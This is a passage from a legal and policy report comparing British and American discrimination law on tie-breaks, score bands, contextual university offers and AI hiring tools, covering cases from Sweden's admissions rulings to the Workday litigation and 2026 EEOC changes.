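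The model put 78% of essays in the same band as the raters did, and was off by two bands on only two essays. But within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale that goes up to 5 in half-point steps, the average gap was 0.21 for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Of the essays that the raters put in the high band, the model also put 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

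Gayed found no sign that the mix of languages in the training essays caused the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of those essays, yet the model scored Korean speakers below average for their band and Spanish speakers above. Two explanations remain. The bands are wide, so the German speakers' essays may have been better than the Japanese speakers' essays in the same band. Or the model may give higher scores for features of style that are not in the marking scheme. The published data do not include the raters' exact scores, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

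Hiding names would not remove a gap of this kind, because the clue is in the writing. It would help with a simpler bias described in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education. In one experiment it covers, ChatGPT 3.5 scored the same piece of writing differently when the prompt described a student of a different race or social background. That model is long out of date, and English exam boards could leave such details out of the prompt.

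Williamson reports a more worrying result from a 2024 study, in which GPT-4o predicted a writer's ethnicity from an essay better than it predicted the essay's score. The gap between its marks and human marks also varied by ethnic group. If an exam board confirmed such a bias, it would need to correct the marking for everyone affected, because a preference at the grade boundary would help only the few students there.

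### Sweden's preference between applicants with equal grades

University places, unlike grades, are often scarce, and grades alone produce many ties. More than a quarter of A-level entries received an A or A* in 2025, so a popular course can have far more applicants with top grades than it has room for. British universities can choose between these applicants using interviews, admissions tests and personal statements. Sweden fills most places by grades or test scores, so it needs a rule for ties. Until 2010 it allowed universities to favour the under-represented sex in a tie.

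Two early Swedish cases involved applicants with unequal grades. Uppsala University had reserved 30 places on its law course for people with immigrant backgrounds, and in 2003 it rejected two women with better marks than all 30. Sweden's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that this was discrimination (de Sieni, *Uppsala discriminated against Swedes*, 2006). In 2005, three women who applied to Örebro University's health promotion programme lost out to three men with lower grades. A court awarded each woman 75,000 kronor (The Local, *Swedish university discriminated against women*, 2007).

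The women's lawyer in the Örebro case, Gunnar Strömmer, accepted that a university could prefer one sex when qualifications were equal, according to The Local's *Female students appeal against positive discrimination* (2007). A later case cast doubt on this. In 2006 and 2007, 44 women with the highest possible marks applied to Sweden's only veterinary programme, for places reserved for applicants from folk high schools, which are colleges for adults. The Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences drew lots among the tied applicants but gave each man six times the chance of each woman, because men were under-represented. Only men got those places, according to Kifinfo's *Sweden ends the use of preferential treatment* (2016).

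Suppose eight women and two men tie for one place. An ordinary lottery gives each of them a 10% chance. If each man is six times as likely to be chosen as each woman, each man has a 30% chance and each woman 5%. A tie-break that always favoured men would give the women no chance, so the university's method was milder than the rule section 159 allows employers to use.

Uppsala District Court still ruled for the women. It found that the lottery treated them worse by giving men a much greater chance of admission, and ordered the state to pay each woman 35,000 kronor, about a third of what they had asked for (reported by The Local). The Svea Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2009. This fits the EU rulings on employment, which require an individual assessment that can override the preference. A lottery weighted by sex has no such assessment, since every man gets the same advantage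 whatever his circumstances.

The Local's *Female students awarded discrimination damages* (2010) reports that Lund University's psychology programme used sex to choose between applicants only when two other criteria had failed to separate them. The university settled out of court with 24 women in February 2010, also for 35,000 kronor each. Because a settlement does not decide the law, the veterinary case is the strongest ruling against a preference between true equals.

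The higher education minister, Tobias Krantz, had already announced plans to abolish the preference. He said that 95% of the people who missed a place because of their sex the previous year were women, according to The Local's *Sweden set to scrap university gender quotas* (2010). The government decided to end the preference in March 2010.

The rule was formally neutral because it also favoured women on courses dominated by men. But those courses had fewer applicants, so ties at the cut-off were less common. Suppose 100 applicants with top grades, 85 of them women, compete for 20 psychology places. A lottery would admit about 17 women and three men, while a strict preference for men would admit all 15 men and five women. On an engineering course with 50 places and 45 qualified applicants, everyone gets in, so the preference for women has no effect.

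### Contextual offers in the UK

Most selective British universities use a different method, the contextual offer. They may ask an applicant who has faced disadvantage for lower grades than the course normally requires, such as ABB instead of AAA. Universities commonly consider whether the applicant has been in care or received free school meals, how well the applicant's school performs, and how many young people from the neighbourhood go to university.

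Contextual admissions, which take account of poverty, schooling or postcode, go further than a tie-break because an applicant with lower grades can take a place from one with higher grades. They usually carry less legal risk, though, because these criteria are not protected characteristics, so using them is not direct discrimination. A rejected applicant could still claim indirect discrimination if the criteria put, for example, one ethnic group at a disadvantage, and the university would then have to justify them.

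Merit can also justify contextual offers. England's former university funding council found in 2014 that students from state schools tended to get better degrees than students from independent schools with the same A-level grades. If so, an AAB from a weak school may predict as good a degree as an AAA from a strong one. A contextual offer then corrects for grades that understate the applicant's ability, much as an employer might correct a biased test. How far to lower the offer is an empirical question, and a reduction larger than the evidence supports gives the applicant a preference.

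A university also has several years to teach its students, so it can reasonably give more weight than some employers to what an applicant could achieve with good teaching. The uncoached applicant who scored 64 on a numerical reasoning test, for example, may not be ready for a job that requires those skills on the first day.

Broad measures of disadvantage misclassify some individuals. A wealthy family may live in a poor neighbourhood, and a poor student may attend a successful school. Free school meals and time in care are better evidence because they are facts about the applicant, although free school meals exclude families just above the income limit.

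The 2020 algorithm and contextual offers use some of the same information in opposite ways. A school's weak record made it harder for a student to get an A under the algorithm, but the same record can reduce the grade the student needs in a contextual offer. The algorithm predicted how the student would have done in an exam after that schooling, while the university is predicting how the student will do after leaving it. A developer building an admissions model would make the same choice by selecting the outcome to predict. A model trained to predict A-level grades would lower the student's score because of the school, while one trained on degree results might raise it.

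## Limits on the same design in the United States

A vendor that built the seven-step tie-break for British employers could sell most of the same software in the United States, but would have to leave out the preference at the end. American law disfavors a preference by race or sex even between people of equal merit, and a separate rule on test scores forbids some ways of programming one.

### The ban on adjusting scores

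Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under a rule Congress added in 1991, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), anyone selecting or referring candidates may not adjust their employment test scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on any of those grounds.

Congress was reacting to a practice called race norming. Public employment offices gave jobseekers an aptitude test and reported each person's rank within their own racial group. If a Black applicant and a white applicant had each beaten 60% of their own group, employers saw the same figure for both, even if the white applicant had answered more questions correctly. Congress banned such adjustments, although a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had recommended keeping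 them in some form.

The ban covers several designs that give the same result as a tie-break. For example, if all scores are whole numbers, adding half a point to every woman's score can only break ties, but it still adjusts scores by sex. A program that sorts candidates by score and then by group does not change the scores, so it probably complies with this rule, though not necessarily with Title VII's general ban on discrimination.

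Adjusting scores by group can be illegal even when the adjustment is accurate. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, a federal appeals court ruling, Posner (2001) gave the example of an employer that adds ten points to every Black candidate's score because it believes Black candidates do the job as well as white candidates who score ten points higher. He considered this forbidden race norming. An employer whose test underrated women by three points would therefore have to fix or replace the test rather than adjust women's scores.

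The section refers to "employment related tests" without defining them. It plainly covers a numerical reasoning test, but it is less clear whether it covers a score that a machine-learning model gives a CV. This uncertainty does little to help employers, because the general ban applies in either case.

### Whether a band alters the results

In 1989 the San Francisco police were under a consent decree, a court-approved settlement of earlier discrimination cases. That year's promotion exams again put minority candidates at a disadvantage, so the city proposed to treat scores within a band as equal. According to Wallace (1992), in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission*, the band for sergeants was 4.0 points wide and included 52 of 747 candidates. The city based the width on the error in one person's score, which makes a band about 30% narrower than one based on the error in the difference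 between two people's scores. The city planned to make 100 promotions in order of score and use the bands for only 15 more.

The city first planned to promote minority candidates ahead of everyone else in the band. The trial court accepted the band but rejected race as the only criterion for choosing within it. The city then added professional conduct, education, and training and experience as criteria alongside race, and the trial and appeal courts both approved the new plan. A British tie-break looks more like the rejected plan, although an individual assessment of each candidate would bring it closer to the approved one.

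The police union also argued that the plan broke the 1991 rule on altering results. It raised the point too late, so the appeal court did not consider it.

Posner answered the question nine years later in a case about Chicago's fire department. The department treated scores in the same band as identical, so a Black firefighter who scored 92 could be ranked equal to a white firefighter who scored 93. Posner compared this to a school replacing marks with letter grades, which removes distinctions too small to mean anything and helps some students while hurting others. Banding is therefore not race norming in itself, but it becomes race norming if an employer adopts it to make Black candidates' lower scores seem higher.

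This test depends on the employer's purpose, which is a problem for the tie-break because the equal-merit zone exists to show when the employer may prefer a candidate from a particular group. An American employer could defend a score band that it based on the reliability of its hiring test, fixed in advance and would have used even without a preference. It could hardly defend a tool that widens the band until the gap between groups closes, as one version of reject option classification does.

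Both cities also had a history of discrimination to remedy. The white firefighters in Chicago conceded that the department had long discriminated deliberately, and only 2.6% of its captains were Black in 1987. The city was later held liable to white candidates for using race in promotions based on the department's 1986 lieutenants' exam. Holderman (2002), the trial judge, wrote that a jury had found that the exam did not discriminate against minorities. Low participation can be enough to meet the first condition of section 159, but an American public employer needs strong evidence that there is discrimination to remedy.

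### Choosing between two equals

Private employers have had slightly more room under two Supreme Court rulings on Title VII. *Weber* (1979) allowed a company to reserve half the places on a training scheme for Black employees, who held less than 2% of its craft jobs in an area where 39% of the workforce was Black. *Johnson* (1987) allowed a public transport agency to promote Diane Joyce over Paul Johnson, although he had scored 75 at interview and she had scored 73. Women held none of the 238 jobs in that category. The court accepted sex as one factor among several because the plan addressed a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated type of job. The American rule was more generous in this respect than section 159, which would have required the agency to show that the two were equally qualified.

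The closest American case to a pure tie-break is *Taxman v. Board of Education of the Township of Piscataway*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1996. A New Jersey school board had to lay off either Sharon Taxman, who is white, or Debra Williams, who is Black. The two business teachers had started on the same day, and the board judged them equally able. It had drawn lots to break earlier ties in seniority, but this time it kept Williams, the department's only Black teacher, for the sake of diversity.

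The court ruled for Taxman, who received about $144,000 in damages. It held that an affirmative action plan must remedy past discrimination or its effects, and this one did not, since Black teachers were not under-represented in the district. The preference was therefore unlawful even though the two teachers were equally qualified. The board settled before the Supreme Court could hear its appeal.

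A British employer would also have lost on these facts, because section 159 does not cover redundancy and the board had no under-representation to address. *Taxman* therefore leaves open the use of a tie-break for a job with a manifest imbalance, but later Supreme Court rulings have made that much riskier.

### Race as a tie-breaker for school places

*Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007) concerned a tie-break for school places that did not consider merit. Seattle let pupils rank its ten high schools. If too many chose the same school, the district first admitted those with a brother or sister there. The second criterion was race. About 41% of the district's pupils were white, and if a school's racial mix differed from the district's by more than ten percentage points (later 15), the district preferred pupils who would bring the school closer to the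 district's mix. The third criterion was distance from the school. A companion case concerned the school district around Louisville, Kentucky, which kept most of its schools between 15% and 50% Black.

The Supreme Court rejected the Seattle and Louisville school plans by five votes to four. Because the districts were public bodies, they had to show that classifying children by race served a compelling interest and was narrowly designed to do so. Seattle had never segregated its schools by law, and a court had already released the Louisville district from its desegregation order, so neither could justify its plan as a remedy for past segregation. The majority also objected that race alone decided some placements and that the plans used crude categories, such as white and non-white.

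Seattle's plan affected about 307 placements in 2000–01, but the district could identify only 52 pupils whom it had sent to a school they had not chosen and would not otherwise have attended. Chief Justice Roberts took this small effect as evidence that the district did not need to use race. In Britain, a small effect on other people helps an employer show that a preference is proportionate. An exact tie-break that adds one or two people per 100 places therefore looks easier to justify in Britain than in the United States, where a court could find it unnecessary because it changes so little.

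Justice Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, thought schools could pursue diversity without classifying individual pupils by race. They could, for example, choose where to build schools, recruit more widely and track results by race. An employer can likewise advertise more widely and monitor its selection rates without using anyone's race to decide who gets a post.

### The Harvard and Ames rulings

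In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had discriminated unlawfully by considering applicants' race. In its final round, Harvard trimmed its list of provisional admissions based on race, alumni parentage, athletic recruitment, and eligibility for financial aid, which is close to a preference at the cut-off. The majority reasoned that when places are limited, favoring some applicants must disadvantage others. It also objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and had no end point.

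The ruling applied the Constitution and a law on bodies that receive federal money to universities, so it did not overturn *Weber* or *Johnson*. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out that Title VII uses almost the same words as the federal funding law. An employer relying on *Weber* or *Johnson* now has to expect a challenge to the rulings themselves.

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) makes it easier for members of majority groups to bring job discrimination claims. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for promotion in favour of a lesbian colleague and then replaced her with a gay man. Some appeal courts required claimants from majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement but did not decide whether Ames had suffered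 discrimination.

After *Ames*, a man who loses to an equally qualified woman can sue on the same terms as she could. A British employer keeps the log in the seven-step procedure to show that it met each condition of section 159, but in an American claim the log would help the man's case because it would record that sex decided the result.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

American employers must also consider disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. The Uniform Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a racial group or one sex as discriminatory unless the employer justifies it. Regulators generally suspect adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer selects 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the women's rate is 67% of the men's.

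The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move away from it. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it would end disparate impact investigations, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office also wants claimants to prove that a specific policy caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

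The opinion does not bind courts or private claimants. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises that employers can still be liable because Title VII has not changed. According to Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027.

On 30 June 2026 the EEOC (2026) also announced that it had rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which gave a defence to employers that relied on them in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse *Weber* or *Johnson*. An employer could still defend a remedial plan in court, but without relying on the guidelines and perhaps against the EEOC.

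In July the EEOC proposed to stop collecting employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their staff. If it does, American employers will find it harder to compare their workforce with those of other employers, a comparison British employers can use to show under-representation.

### Workday and the state laws

Private claimants are still bringing disparate impact claims over AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The claims now cover race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Workday denies the claims and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

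On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, because the applicants say it runs its tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She rejected Workday's argument that California law did not apply to people outside the state who sought jobs in other states and countries (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). If higher courts agree, a Californian vendor that ran a lawful British tie-break for a job in Leeds might face a claim under California law from the losing candidate. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and did not involve a tie-break preference.

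Three weeks earlier, the court had ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Applicants may therefore struggle to find out what a vendor knows about gaps between groups.

State and local laws on AI hiring mostly require testing and disclosure:

- New York City has enforced a law since July 2023 under which employers must commission an independent bias audit of certain tools and publish the results by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio.
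- In Illinois, since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect or use ZIP codes as a substitute for protected characteristics, and they must tell applicants about the AI.
- California's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, and make evidence of bias testing relevant to a claim.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

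None of these laws permits an employer to close a gap by preferring one group at the cut-off. If a New York audit showed a ratio of 67% for women, the employer could look for a better test or model, but Title VII would still forbid adding points to women's scores.

### Colour-blind and anti-subordination readings

American judges disagree about what equality requires. Some take a colour-blind view, under which the law protects each person from being classified by race, whatever the purpose. Supporters of this view argue that officials cannot be trusted to decide which groups deserve help, that preferences teach people to see one another as members of groups, and that the person who loses a place did not cause the disadvantage being remedied. Their case is strong when candidates are tied, because the employer can draw lots without hiring a weaker candidate.

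On the anti-subordination reading, the law aims to end the lower status of long-excluded groups, so a measure that includes them differs from one that keeps them out. McKee dissented on these grounds in *Taxman v. Board of Education of the Township of Piscataway*. He wrote that the country had "come full circle", since Congress had passed the law in 1964 to move towards an integrated society. A tie also favours this view, because a lottery does nothing to correct the imbalance left by earlier discrimination.

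People who hold the two readings also disagree about disparate impact. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pushed employers into racial discrimination to avoid liability for unequal results. Supporters of disparate impact reply that without it an employer can keep a test that screens out a group and has little to do with the job.

Title VII protects "any individual", which fits the colour-blind reading better, though the statute's history gives real support to the other reading. The current Supreme Court clearly leans towards the colour-blind reading.

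### What has to be switched off

Most of the design is usable in both countries, because most of it concerns measuring merit.

| Part of the design | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Job-related criteria and one cut-off for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| A band based on the test's reliability | Yes, if narrow enough | Yes, if not adopted to raise a group's scores |
| A further assessment or lottery for tied candidates | Yes | Yes |
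| Monitoring selection rates by group | Yes | Yes, and sometimes compulsory |
| Choosing a less discriminatory model before applications open | Yes | Probably |
| Showing a reviewer who belongs to an under-represented group | Yes, with data protection safeguards | Switch off |
| Preferring that group in a tie | Yes, if section 159 is met | Switch off, except under a remedial plan that lawyers have approved |
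| Adding points or lowering the cut-off for a group | Almost certainly unlawful | Unlawful |

An American employer should choose between models using past data and keep to its choice once real applicants have scores. The court in the San Francisco case had earlier stopped the city from reweighting the parts of an exam to improve minority candidates' results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' exam after white candidates had done best, because the city lacked strong evidence that using them would make it liable. The Supreme Court left employers free to consider, before a test, how to make it fair to every group.

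A hiring tool could keep the tie-break for disabled applicants in both the UK and the United States, subject to state law and to American limits on asking about disability before a job offer. The Americans with Disabilities Act gives non-disabled people no claim for being treated less favourably than disabled people, and the 1991 rule on scores does not mention disability.
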